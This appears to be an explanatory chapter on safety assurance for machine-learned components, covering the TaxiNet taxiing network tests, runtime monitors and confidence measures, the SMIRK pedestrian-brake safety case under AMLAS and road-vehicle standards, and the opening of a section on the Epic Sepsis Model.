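In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) looked for the conditions in which TaxiNet fails. Boeing did not at first tell the group's Berkeley researchers which images TaxiNet was trained on, so they could not aim their tests at known gaps in the training data. They later learned the details, trained their own copy of the network and repeated the experiments, with similar results. The figures below come from the repeated experiments.

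Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Many test runs started off-centre, and for these the aircraft had to get within 1.5 m in 10 seconds and stay there until the simulation ended at 30 seconds. A flight simulator, X-Plane, drew the camera images and calculated the aircraft's motion. For each run, the test software chose the aircraft's distance along the runway, its offset, its heading, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day. It then scored how close the aircraft had come to breaking the requirement. In the simplest case, where the aircraft must stay within 1.5 m throughout, the score is

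ρ = 1.5 − (largest distance from the centreline, in metres)

An aircraft that strays 1.2 m scores 0.3, and one that strays 4 m scores −2.5. Deviations of 0.1 m and 1.2 m would both pass a pass/fail test, but the score distinguishes them, so a search algorithm can move towards conditions in which the margin shrinks.

Failures were so common that random sampling found many. In more than 4,000 runs, the aircraft met the requirement in 55.2% and left the runway in 9.1%. The runs are useful for finding where failures cluster, but these percentages do not estimate how often TaxiNet would fail in service. The runs began up to 8 m from the centreline and up to 30° off the runway's heading, and few real taxi runs would start that far off.

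The network performed consistently poorly in the dim light of early morning. Its performance collapsed between about 1,350 and 1,500 m along the runway, where another runway crosses it and interrupts the painted markings. At 8 am the network did much worse under dark cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did better under cloud. Brightness didn't explain the poorer clear-sky result at 2 pm, because the network did very well at noon. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon, and that cloud makes the shadow much fainter. When they reran a cloudless day with shadows switched off in the simulator, the erratic afternoon scores disappeared.

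They also reran the failed cases with the true offset and heading in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the network caused the failures, not the steering controller.

### What retraining fixed

The researchers next trained new versions on images from their own random scenarios, with the same number of images and the same training settings as before.

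| Version | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New images, chosen at random | 82% | 3.9% |
| New images, spread evenly over the conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| New images, with extra ones from the runway's start and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

If each version had about 4,000 runs, the difference between 82% and 83% could be due to chance, but the fall in runway departures from 3.9% to 0.6% (roughly 156 to 24) is too large for that. Retraining also removed the dependence on cloud and time of day.

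The intersection remained difficult. When the network was retrained with extra images of it, the aircraft rarely left the runway there but still strayed by several metres, and this version did worse on the rest of the runway than the other two retrained ones. The researchers also took the network that scored 82% and trained it further on a data set with 20% more images. Its score rose to 85% when the added images were general ones but fell to 73% when they all showed the intersection. Testing only the intersection after this repair could have missed the damage elsewhere.

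Fremont and colleagues say a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and note that Boeing never meant to deploy this prototype. They suggest larger training sets and more rounds of testing and repair. Both would help, but each round of testing finds only the failures that its scenarios can produce, so an aircraft that uses such a network also needs protection from the failures that remain.

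### The Simplex architecture, step by step

On a taxiing aircraft, the Simplex architecture that protected the F-15 works as follows.

1. The untrusted controller, here TaxiNet with its steering software, proposes a command.
2. A monitor estimates the aircraft's position without using the network, and calculates how large the error in that estimate could be.
3. The monitor predicts where the aircraft would come to rest if the fallback took over.
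4. If that point is safely on the runway, the switch passes on the network's command. Otherwise the trusted fallback takes over and brakes.
5. The network regains control only when a separate test shows that conditions have improved.

An invented example shows how early the system has to switch to the fallback. Suppose the runway's edge is 10 m from the centreline, the aircraft is heading 5° towards it at 10 m/s, and the brakes slow it by 2 m/s². The aircraft needs 25 m to stop and drifts 2.2 m sideways as it does. If the monitor's position estimate could be wrong by 1.5 m, the fallback has to start by the time the estimated distance from the centreline reaches 6.3 m. At 5 m/s, the stopping distance is 6.25 m and the drift 0.5 m, so the switch can wait until 8 m.

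The safety argument then depends on the monitor, the switch and the brakes. A bad network makes the aircraft stop often but should not take it off the runway. This appeals to aviation engineers because certified software must have no unintended functions, and nobody can rule those out for a large network.

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a version that Collins Aerospace built around the taxiing network. It has three position monitors. One adds up GPS velocity readings, another finds the painted line with conventional image processing, and an inertial monitor adds up accelerations when the other two are unavailable. A selector uses whichever estimate has the highest confidence. A contingency manager then commands the aircraft to taxi at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the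 aircraft avoids some unnecessary stops. The engineers generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness.

To test the design, the team deliberately used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and steered the aircraft at 4 pm, and another was trained only on afternoon images and steered it at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Each demonstration covered a single case, so the results do not establish a failure rate.

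Cofer asks whether engineers can build monitors and fallbacks that are simpler to verify than the network. For taxiing they probably can, because the network has to hold the aircraft within 1.5 m of a line, while the monitor only has to check that the aircraft will stay on the pavement, and the fallback is to stop. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent of stopping. Even on the ground, the monitors are not fully independent of the network. The image-processing monitor relies on the same painted line, so both could fail to detect it at the same intersection, and safety would then depend on GPS and the inertial sensors.

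De Niza, Andersson and Moreno describe small verified components, called enforcers, that check each output of an unverifiable program before it takes effect. *GUARDIAN* (2026) corrects the steering command instead of braking. It calculates the range of positions the aircraft might be in from each image and adjusts the command accordingly. In a simulated example, an attacker altered the camera images and the unprotected aircraft broke the safety limit. With *GUARDIAN*'s filter, the aircraft stayed on the runway from the same starting point, and each calculation took about 0.03 seconds.

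Monitors can also check the network rather than the aircraft. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) divides such monitors into those that check the operating conditions, those that reject inputs unlike the training data, and those that look for anomalies in the model's internal states or outputs. The paper tries this scheme on runway detection during landing. Such monitors can give an earlier warning than a position check, but they can also raise false alarms on unusual images and miss wrong estimates made from familiar-looking ones.

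### Turning confidence into a number

A GPS monitor gives a position and an error bound. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, instead calculate how probable it is that a claim in the assurance case is true at this moment. They worked with a taxiing system from an industrial partner, whose network had about 100 layers and more than two million parameters. The claim was that the aircraft is within 2 m of the centreline, so the number they wanted was

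Pr(|true cross-track error| < 2 m)

The monitor calculates confidence in the claim with a dynamic Bayesian network, a statistical model that updates probabilities over time. The model divides the width of the runway into nine strips, seven of them within 2 m of the centreline, and assigns each a probability of containing the aircraft. At each step it starts from the previous probabilities and the taxiing network's last estimates, because those estimates determined how the aircraft steered. It then adjusts the probabilities to fit the current camera image, using 280 decision trees trained to match images to strips. A detector flags unfamiliar images, and the model gives them less weight. The confidence in the claim is the sum of the probabilities for the seven inner strips.

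The model can also predict ahead without new images, in six steps of 0.33 seconds. This period is based on how long the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the 2 m line. In one test, confidence in the current position was about 95%.

*Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, measured uncertainty only in the network's estimates and not in the rest of the system. An aircraft with an accurate estimate of its position can still be 3 m off the line, for instance because the controller responds too slowly.

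The system turns the confidence figure into a command to continue, slow down or stop, and a display shows the figure to the safety observers. The figure also supports a dynamic assurance case, which engineers keep up to date with evidence from operation. In *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues similarly aimed to turn the assurance argument into "a dynamic, operational concept" in their part of the DARPA programme. Asaadi and colleagues would update the figure during a taxi run but revise the written argument only between runs, because people read it. They left the link between the figure and the written argument to later work.

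### False alarms and missed alarms

Asaadi and colleagues treat the claim as false when the model gives a probability of at least 30% that the aircraft is more than 2 m from the centreline. They chose the 30% threshold with their industrial partner to keep the aircraft on the runway without making it stop too often.

They then measured both kinds of mistake in simulation. In one test, a network trained in clear weather ran under an overcast sky at 12:15. The network's own estimate missed 99% of the cases in which the aircraft was beyond the 2 m limit, while the Bayesian model missed 1%. But the Bayesian model also raised an alarm in 20% of the cases in which the aircraft was within the limit, and the network raised none.

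This trade-off is better the more often the aircraft strays. Suppose it is outside 2 m in 1% of 10,000 checks, which makes 100 real violations. The network alone misses 99 of them. The model misses 1 but adds 1,980 false alarms, so only about 5% of its alarms are genuine. Using the model is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 20 times as harmful as a false alarm. If the aircraft strays in only 0.1% of checks, a miss has to be more than 200 times as harmful. The trade-off was much better under a clear sky at 11:45, when the model cut missed violations from 80% to 20% and gave false alarms in 2% of safe cases. With violations in 1% of checks, the model is then worthwhile if a miss is more than about 3.3 times as harmful as a false alarm.

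Although leaving the runway can destroy an aircraft, a ratio of 20 may be hard to accept, because an aircraft that crosses the 2 m line usually still has several metres of pavement to spare, and false alarms can be dangerous too. An aircraft that stops on an active runway is in the way of the next one to land, and crews learn to ignore a system whose alarms are wrong 19 times out of 20. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) assesses a monitor by its effect on both safety and the vehicle's mission, and holds that a good one raises safety without reducing availability.

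If errors in successive images were independent, waiting for three alarms in a row before stopping would cut false alarms from 20% to 0.8% and still catch 97% of violations. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because an overcast sky that causes an error in one image is still there in the next. Waiting for two more images would also use 0.66 of the 2 seconds available.

### Updating a safety argument in operation

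More recent work uses safety performance indicators to connect runtime measurements to particular claims in a safety case. The idea comes from UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products. Each indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, and crossing the threshold means that the claim tied to it has failed. Some indicators, such as the share of objects that a detector misses, give warning before harm occurs, but others, such as accident counts, come too late to prevent it.

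Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, show how an indicator can change the confidence in its claim. Their example is a car's detector for traffic cones at roadworks, in simulation. Subjective logic, the calculus they use, splits an opinion about a claim into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. They depend on the number of favourable observations r, the number of unfavourable ones s, and a constant W. With n = r + s + W, the three parts are

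b = r/n, d = s/n and u = W/n

W is usually 2 for a yes-or-no claim. It makes an opinion uncertain when there is little evidence and stops mattering as evidence accumulates.

Before release, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. n is therefore 2,442, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. These figures leave out the extra uncertainty that the researchers add by hand because the test data may be imperfect. In operation, the indicator examines 10 frames at a time and counts a violation in any frame where the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones.

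If 2 of the 10 frames are violations, the opinion about the indicator is b = 8/12 = 0.667, d = 2/12 = 0.167 and u = 0.167. Adding the new counts to the old ones gives 2,342 successes and 108 failures. Belief in the claim then falls only from 0.956 to 0.955, even though the car missed half the cones in two of the new frames.

The method therefore adds a penalty after combining the evidence, moving a fraction of the belief to disbelief in proportion to the disbelief in the indicator. If that fraction equals the indicator's disbelief, 0.167, belief drops to 0.955 × 0.833 = 0.796 and disbelief rises to 0.203. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose reopening a claim for review when its confidence drops below a set value, such as 0.95. Under that rule, this claim would reopen, whereas it would not have done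 so with simple addition. They have so far implemented only the part of their framework that applies before release.

Belief recovers slowly by design, and in this example it would need about 7,500 clean frames to return to 0.95. The large test set doesn't reduce the penalty, but it means each clean window afterwards raises belief only slightly. Adding uncertainty at the start, as the researchers did, speeds up recovery.

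After a penalty, the belief is closer to an alarm level than an estimate of how often the detector works, so a belief of 0.80 does not mean that the detector finds 80% of cones. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues openly put a quick response ahead of agreement with ordinary probability theory. That is reasonable for deciding when to slow down or investigate, but a regulator should not read the belief as a failure rate. The method also treats successive windows as independent, although they may show the same badly placed cones.

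A more practical difficulty is that calculating the indicator requires knowing which cones the detector missed. The simulator supplies this information, but a car on the road would need another source, such as a second sensor or later human labelling. Checking for errors is easier on a taxiing aircraft, which can compare the network's estimate with GPS.

### One number for many situations

A single confidence figure can hide a bad result in a rare situation. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) keep a separate opinion, meaning an expected success rate and its uncertainty, for each combination of conditions, such as fog at dawn or dusk. They tested the method on a detector trained on a large set of American driving images. Over all conditions, the detector found 16,101 people and missed 8,549. The expected success rate is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), where r is the number found and s the number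 missed, which gives 0.653 with almost no uncertainty. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found 5 people and missed 17, which gives 0.25 with an uncertainty of 0.083.

Those 22 people are fewer than one in a thousand of the total, so the overall figure would have fallen only from 0.6532 to 0.6530 if the detector had missed all of them. The overall figure therefore barely reflects performance in fog, although the 0.25 would matter to a driver who commutes through it in autumn.

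The car's situation may be uncertain, so the method divides each observation between the possible situations by probability. Suppose the car fails to detect a person when the probability of fog at dusk is 80% and that of a clear day is 20%. The count of misses in fog rises from 17 to 17.8, and the expected success rate there falls from 0.250 to 0.242. The clear-day count rises by 0.2 to 1,484.2, which leaves its rate at 0.650.

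Splitting the data leaves many situations with hardly any data, since ten yes-or-no conditions already make 1,024 situations. The test set had only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. For this situation, the formula gives an expected success rate of 0.33, nearly all of it from the starting assumption, and an uncertainty of 0.67. The uncertainty is more useful in such cases because engineers can use it to decide where to collect data or whether to exclude the condition.

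### When the figure is precise and the model is wrong

All these numbers depend on a model of the world, so they can be wrong even when the arithmetic is right. The taxiing results allow a rough check. The Bayesian model raises an alarm only when it calculates at least a 30% probability of a violation, so if its probabilities were accurate, at least 30% of its alarms would be genuine. With the error rates measured under the overcast sky, the alarms reach that share only if the aircraft is outside the 2 m limit at least 8% of the time. If it strays less often, the model's probabilities overstate the danger.

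The model can also understate it. Asaadi and colleagues consider it an advantage that the model spreads its probability uniformly when given unfamiliar data. If that means equally over the nine strips, the two outer strips together get 2/9, or 22%, which is below the 30% threshold. The system could then count the claim as true even when the model's output gives no information about where the aircraft is. A rule that also took the spread of the probabilities into account would prevent this.

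Dividing the evidence by situation helps only if someone chooses the right divisions. A table sorted by weather and time of day would average results from the runway intersection into every cell. It would show that performance is poor on clear afternoons, but not that the aircraft's shadow is the cause. On a runway pointing in another direction, the shadow would fall across the image at different hours, so the table would identify the wrong hours as dangerous. Herd, Kelly and Trapp acknowledge that their method cannot account for situations nobody has thought of. The method also never discounts old observations, so years of good data could mask a recent decline.

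This objection is strong against using the figures as proof of safety, but weaker against calculating them at all. A written argument that the monitor "performs adequately in overcast weather" contains the same assumptions and is harder to test. The 30% threshold is a number, so the checks above could show it to be wrong. The figures are most trustworthy as triggers for slowing or stopping the aircraft, or for reopening a claim, provided something outside the model, such as GPS, can stop the aircraft when the model is wrong.

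Fremont and colleagues noticed that the X-Plane simulator seemed to draw rain only when its rain setting reached about 25%, so their tests contain no light rain. Tests on real aircraft have to fill such gaps. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing has demonstrated experimental taxiing and runway-safety systems based on machine learning, in a joint project with EASA to work out what regulators should require. Boeing (2025) describes tests that year in which a single-engine Cessna taxied at a NASA site in California while its pilots monitored it, largely hands-off. The company was analysing the data to see whether everything had worked as designed, and planned more laboratory and field tests.

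## A complete safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake

Companies rarely publish the safety cases of products with learned components, so outsiders usually see only fragments. However, a group of Swedish companies and research institutes released the whole safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake they built in a car simulator, along with its source code and images. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) say they believe this is the first fully open safety case for a machine-learning component in a driver-assistance system. They also warn against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

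A radar tracks objects ahead and calculates the time to collision by dividing the distance by the closing speed. If this time is under 4 seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image. A second network checks whether the detected object resembles the training images, and a few hand-written rules reject absurd results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the first network finds a pedestrian and the detection passes both checks, the car brakes at full power.

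The team chose the easiest operating conditions it could. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. The safety case still needed 34 items of evidence and argument.

### The method behind the case

The list of 34 items comes from AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring a machine-learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the first version. AMLAS has six stages: scoping, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. At each stage, the developers produce items such as a data set or a test log and use them to fill in an argument pattern, which is a template for one part of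 the safety case. According to *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the method mainly covers models that finish learning from labelled examples before release.

### From a hazard to a number

Scoping starts from the requirement on the whole system: SMIRK must brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. At a workshop, the team identified two ways the system could violate this requirement. The car could miss a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, although the driver can still brake. The car could also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which engineers call ghost braking. This can be fatal too, and the team judged that the driver would have no chance to counteract it. The team assigned both hazards to the component that recognises pedestrians, so the safety case covers this component and not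 the radar or the brakes.

In the requirements stage, the team turned the rule into requirements for the component. The "if" became a requirement to recognise pedestrians whenever the radar reports less than 4 seconds to collision. The "only if" became a requirement to reject objects that do not resemble the training data. This differs slightly from rejecting non-pedestrians, because a real pedestrian can also look unlike the training data.

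To limit ghost braking, the component may make false detections within 80 m in at most 0.1% of images. For missed pedestrians, it must find people with 93% accuracy within 80 m and miss no more than 7% within 50 m. Another limit covers misses that come close together, because the car can tolerate losing a person in one frame but not in several. In 99% of five-frame sequences (half a second of video), the component may miss a pedestrian at most once.

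The team took the 93% figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance and confirmed in trials that SMIRK could reach it. The trials show that the target is achievable, but not that it is safe enough. Paterson and colleagues suggest a better derivation in their example of a stop-sign detector. They start from the acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, account for how many signs a car encounters and how many frames show each one, and conclude that the detector must detect the sign in 95% of frames. They still consider the choice of precise measures an open question.

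### Eight figures and five shapes

The data stage applies Ashmore and colleagues' criteria of relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. The simulator's catalogue had eight suitable human figures. Each walked or ran through 616 scripted scenarios, crossing the road at various angles or moving along it. Five geometric shapes, representing objects that should not trigger the brakes, each crossed the road 20 times. The team used different human figures for training and testing.

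| Use | People | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Training and tuning | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Developers' own tests | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Independent verification | Woman in business clothes, boy, male road worker | Cube, pyramid |

This separation makes the tests more informative, because the network cannot score well by memorising a figure. But it also means that the network was trained on only three figures, all adults. One data requirement was to include every type of pedestrian in the operating conditions. The full dataset meets this requirement, but the training set contains no children or road workers.

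To check the balance of its pedestrian figures, the team compared them with Swedish accident statistics, in which men make up 57% of the pedestrians killed and women 31%. The team used 50% men and 37.5% women to reduce the risk that the system would work less well for women.

In the learning stage, the team trained YOLOv5s, an open-source network with about 7.5 million parameters that draws a box around each person it finds and attaches a confidence score. The developers accepted detections with a score of at least 0.448, a threshold they chose to keep false detections at 0.1% on the tuning images. A detection counts as correct if its box matches the true one well enough, which they measured as

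IoU = (area that both boxes cover) / (area that at least one box covers)

The limit was 0.5, which two boxes of equal size reach when they share two-thirds of their area. A loose box around a real child therefore counts as a false detection, although braking would be the right response. Borg and colleagues found this so confusing for newcomers that they recommend internal training on it.

### The detector for unfamiliar objects

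The 0.448 threshold did not keep false detections within the limit for new shapes. In the developers' own tests, the network made 444 false detections in 105,588 images within 80 m (0.42%, four times the limit), mostly of cones and spheres. This average understates the problem because 96% of the images contain a pedestrian. In the 4,095 that do not, the network falsely detected one about 10% of the time.

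SMIRK therefore relies on its second network, an autoencoder, to prevent ghost braking. An autoencoder compresses an image into a much smaller set of numbers, here 1,024, and then tries to rebuild the image from them. It learns to do this well for images like those it trained on and usually does worse on others. The difference between the original pixels x and the rebuilt pixels x′ gives an error score

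E = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where n is the number of pixel values. SMIRK rejects an object if E is above 0.004. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this corresponds to a typical error of about 6% of the brightness range.

The team set the threshold using the tuning images, which included some cylinders. It chose a value at which the number of rejected images roughly equaled the number of cylinder images. Cylinders made up 0.23% of the development data, so if the 27,843 tuning images had the same share, the threshold was based on about 64 images of one shape.

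The autoencoder's performance also depended on which part of the image it received. When the team gave it the whole camera image, it responded to nightfall and heavy fog but not to a cone, because the background dominated the score. Cutting out the detected object and stretching it to the proportions of an average pedestrian worked best. Even then, the autoencoder could not reliably tell cylinders from people at close range, so the team switched it off for objects less than 10 m away. At 70 km/h, the car covers that distance in half a second. Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it regardless of later frames.

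In the developers' tests, the autoencoder cut false detections from 444 to 13. It rejected every cone and sphere, and the remaining 13 were loose bounding boxes around real people.

### Independent verification

Engineers from a partner company who had not worked on the model then tested it on the verification images.

| Requirement | Limit | Pedestrian network alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
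| Pedestrian found, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrian missed, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% as specified, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first row gives a percentage of all images, including those without a pedestrian, so a perfect network would score only 96.3%. The ghost-braking result is good because the autoencoder rejected every cube and pyramid, and the 23 remaining false detections were badly fitting boxes around real people, 21 of them within 50 m. The component also did well on the first child the pedestrian network was shown, finding the boy in 99.4% of images within 80 m with the autoencoder running.

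The verification concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements, but the last row contradicts this. The specification requires 99% of sequences to have no more than one miss, so at most 1% may have more. The test report allows 3%. SMIRK's result of 2.3% is within the test report's limit but exceeds the specification's. Either limit may be a mistake, and Borg and colleagues do not explain the difference. Under the specification, neither version meets all four requirements. The pedestrian network alone makes too many false detections, and adding the autoencoder causes too many clusters of misses.

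Most of these misses involve one figure, a road worker. The autoencoder rejected 2,762 correct detections, all within 50 m, and 92% of them were of the worker. Misses of the worker rose from 54 to 2,600, out of about 67,600 images, while misses of the woman in business clothes rose only from 74 to 87. This is probably because nobody in the training images wore work clothes. If so, the autoencoder met its requirement, but the requirement was wrong. Borg and colleagues report the worker's results under "males" because he was the only adult man in the verification set. Their list of known weaknesses includes children and partly hidden people but not road workers, who spend more time on the road than most pedestrians.

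The monitor on the taxiing aircraft stopped the aircraft when the network's output was doubtful. SMIRK, by contrast, does not brake when a detection is doubtful and leaves the decision to the driver, so each mistaken rejection adds to the risk of failing to brake for a pedestrian. The safety case has to show that the reduction in unnecessary braking justifies this added risk.

### How far such detectors can be relied on

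Research on out-of-distribution detection gives little reason to expect a better algorithm to remove this problem. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, reviewed methods for every stage of development and criticised researchers who equate "unfamiliar" with "unsafe". SMIRK's pedestrian network, for example, recognised the unfamiliar road worker almost every time.

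Detectors work best on inputs that are very different from the training data. They have more trouble with inputs close to it, such as an object with the same texture or outline as a pedestrian. Hodge and colleagues note that the error score SMIRK uses is less accurate for these borderline inputs. Combining it with a measure of how far the compressed image lies from the average training image can help. They also cite a model trained on captioned pictures that detected close cases with over 90% accuracy, but someone had to anticipate the unfamiliar classes and supply their names.

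Few researchers have verified these detectors in safety-critical uses, and there are no theoretical guarantees of performance for neural networks. There is also little evidence from real-world use for monitoring in general. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies and found that few had evaluated their mechanisms in realistic production settings.

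Hodge and colleagues recommend setting measurable targets for how many unfamiliar inputs a detector must catch and how many familiar ones it may reject by mistake. SMIRK's requirement to reject unfamiliar objects included no numerical target. A limit on mistaken rejections for each type of pedestrian would have exposed the problem with the road worker.

### Deployment in the simulator

The last stage of AMLAS puts the component into the complete system. From 2,430 possible combinations of pedestrian, speed, angle and distance, the team chose 25 scenarios that together contain every pair of settings. It added 13 in which a shape crosses the road, then repeated all 38 with random changes of up to 10%.

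The car braked for the pedestrian in all 25 original scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 15 m away and braking cut the car's speed from 11 to 3.1 m/s. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 m away and the car's speed fell only from 16 to 15.99 m/s. They were closing at about 19 m/s, so the car had roughly one second before impact, and ordinary brakes should slow a car much more in that time. The radar may have reported the danger late, which the test would not show because it measured SMIRK's delay from the radar's first report.

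The road worker appeared in four of the 25 scenarios, and SMIRK braked without delay each time. The rejected images did not prevent braking in those runs, but four runs are too few to show that they never would. SMIRK did not brake for a shape in any of 26 runs, including the randomised ones. If these runs were a random sample of such encounters, the true rate of ghost braking could still be as high as 11% (at 95% confidence).

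*2.3 Implementing requirements using ML*, undated York guidance by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, advises designers to make the wider system tolerate an occasional wrong output and to monitor the surroundings as well as the model. SMIRK checks the detected object and applies rules to the result. But the team gave up its check for fog and darkness when it stopped giving the autoencoder the whole image, and none of the components it describes directly confirms that the car is still in its approved conditions.

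The 2025 version of AMLAS includes more work at this stage than the version SMIRK followed. Developers now record their assumptions about the car's hardware, software and surroundings, test the model again on the final hardware, and plan how to detect broken assumptions throughout the system's life. The hardware test matters because engineers often compress a network to fit a small computer, which can make the network less accurate.

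### Where the road-vehicle standards fit

AMLAS covers only the learned component, and Paterson and colleagues say developers must combine it with standards for the whole vehicle. Four documents are relevant, and each deals with a different kind of problem.

ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken camera cable or a software bug that stops the brake signal. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how well the driver can control it. The rating determines how rigorous the development must be. SMIRK's workshop used this type of analysis.

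ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when every component works as designed, such as a car braking for a traffic cone. ISO 26262 offers little help with these. Under ISO 21448, developers look for the conditions that trigger such behaviour, change the design or restrict its use, and estimate the likelihood of encountering hazardous situations they have not yet discovered. The standard covers foreseeable misuse but not deliberate attacks. It was still a draft when the SMIRK team applied it, and it became a full standard in 2022. The team found that it combined well with AMLAS, because ISO 21448 addresses the whole system and AMLAS specifies the evidence for the learned part.

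ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for artificial intelligence that the two older documents lack, including requirements for data sets, training, testing and monitoring in use. It is a "publicly available specification", which needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard. Paterson and colleagues count it among the industry guidance that AMLAS has supported.

UL 4600, published in 2020, covers safety cases for products that drive without human supervision, so it would not formally apply to a driver aid like SMIRK. It lists the subjects that a safety case must address and calls for independent assessment, but it doesn't set a maximum accident rate or prescribe a particular test. A developer could comply with all four documents and still have to decide and defend how many missed pedestrians are acceptable.

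### What the simulation leaves unproved

The weakest evidence concerns objects that are not pedestrians. The simulated world contains only what somebody has scripted, and its scenery hardly changes apart from moving clouds. The team trained the system on one non-pedestrian shape and tested it on four others. A real country road has deer, postboxes, scarecrows and posters of people, and rejecting a pyramid is little evidence that the system would reject any of these. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how to specify such counterexamples for simulated data.

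The radar evidence is just as limited, since every shape had the same simple radar signature and every pedestrian had the same human signature. In earlier work, Borg and others ran very similar scenarios in two simulators and got considerably different results, so some of SMIRK's figures may depend as much on the simulator as on the brake.

The operating conditions also leave out much of the danger. Braking without reason is dangerous mainly because another car may hit the vehicle from behind, and SMIRK's road has no other cars. The requirements also exclude people sitting or lying on the road. Covering dusk, rain or a second pedestrian would require new data, new tests and a review of the safety argument. To claim that a vehicle is safe on public roads, its maker needs evidence from driving there, which Waymo has collected on a large scale.

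### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objected in 2011 that safety cases set the wrong task, because people who have to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. One example is the safety case for the British Nimrod, an aircraft of which one was lost after catching fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry found that those who prepared the safety case widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway after some 30 years of service, and that they failed to identify the fire risk.

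SMIRK gives the objection some support. Three members of the project met after the system tests and decided that its two main requirements had passed. The missed detections of the road worker and the 2.3% were both in the team's own results, yet the team found nothing wrong during verification. These may be simple oversights, but both favour the system. Responsibility is also hard to trace, because the companies feared legal liability and the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what.

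Defenders of safety cases reply that engineers who work through a checklist can be just as biased, and record less of their reasoning for others to examine. Haddon-Cave wanted to make safety cases shorter and clearer, not abolish them. SMIRK also supports this reply, because its team published both the specified 1% and the tested 3%, so anyone can compare them. However, most companies keep their safety cases confidential, so only the assessors they choose can make such comparisons.

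Another answer is to ask people to look for reasons to doubt the safety case. Paterson and colleagues want independent testers to collect verification data with an "adversarial mindset", favouring realistic cases that are likely to make the system fail. In their Assurance 2.0 approach, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby ask authors to record every reason they can find to doubt a claim, then answer it or accept the remaining risk. Looking for doubts meets Leveson's objection better than openness alone, provided that the people who do it do not depend on the project's success. For SMIRK, such a reviewer could have started with the road worker, put several more workers in different clothing in front of the car, and counted how often it braked.

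## How updates to medical AI are approved in advance

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018 and has since released a second. Hundreds of American hospitals have used the model. Every 15 minutes, it gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. A high score alerts staff that the patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs early treatment.

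University of Michigan researchers compared the Epic Sepsis Model's scores with what happened to 27,697 patients in 38,455 hospitalisations (Wong, Otles and colleagues, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The retrospective study used records from December 2018 to October 2019 (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021). Patients developed sepsis in 7% of the hospitalisations.

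The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, below the range of 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random scoring would give 0.5 and a perfect model would give 1.

The model detected only 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. About 70 patients in every 1,000 hospitalisations develop sepsis, so at those rates the model detects 23 of them and misses 47. It raises an alert for about 190 patients, about 170 of whom do not have sepsis.

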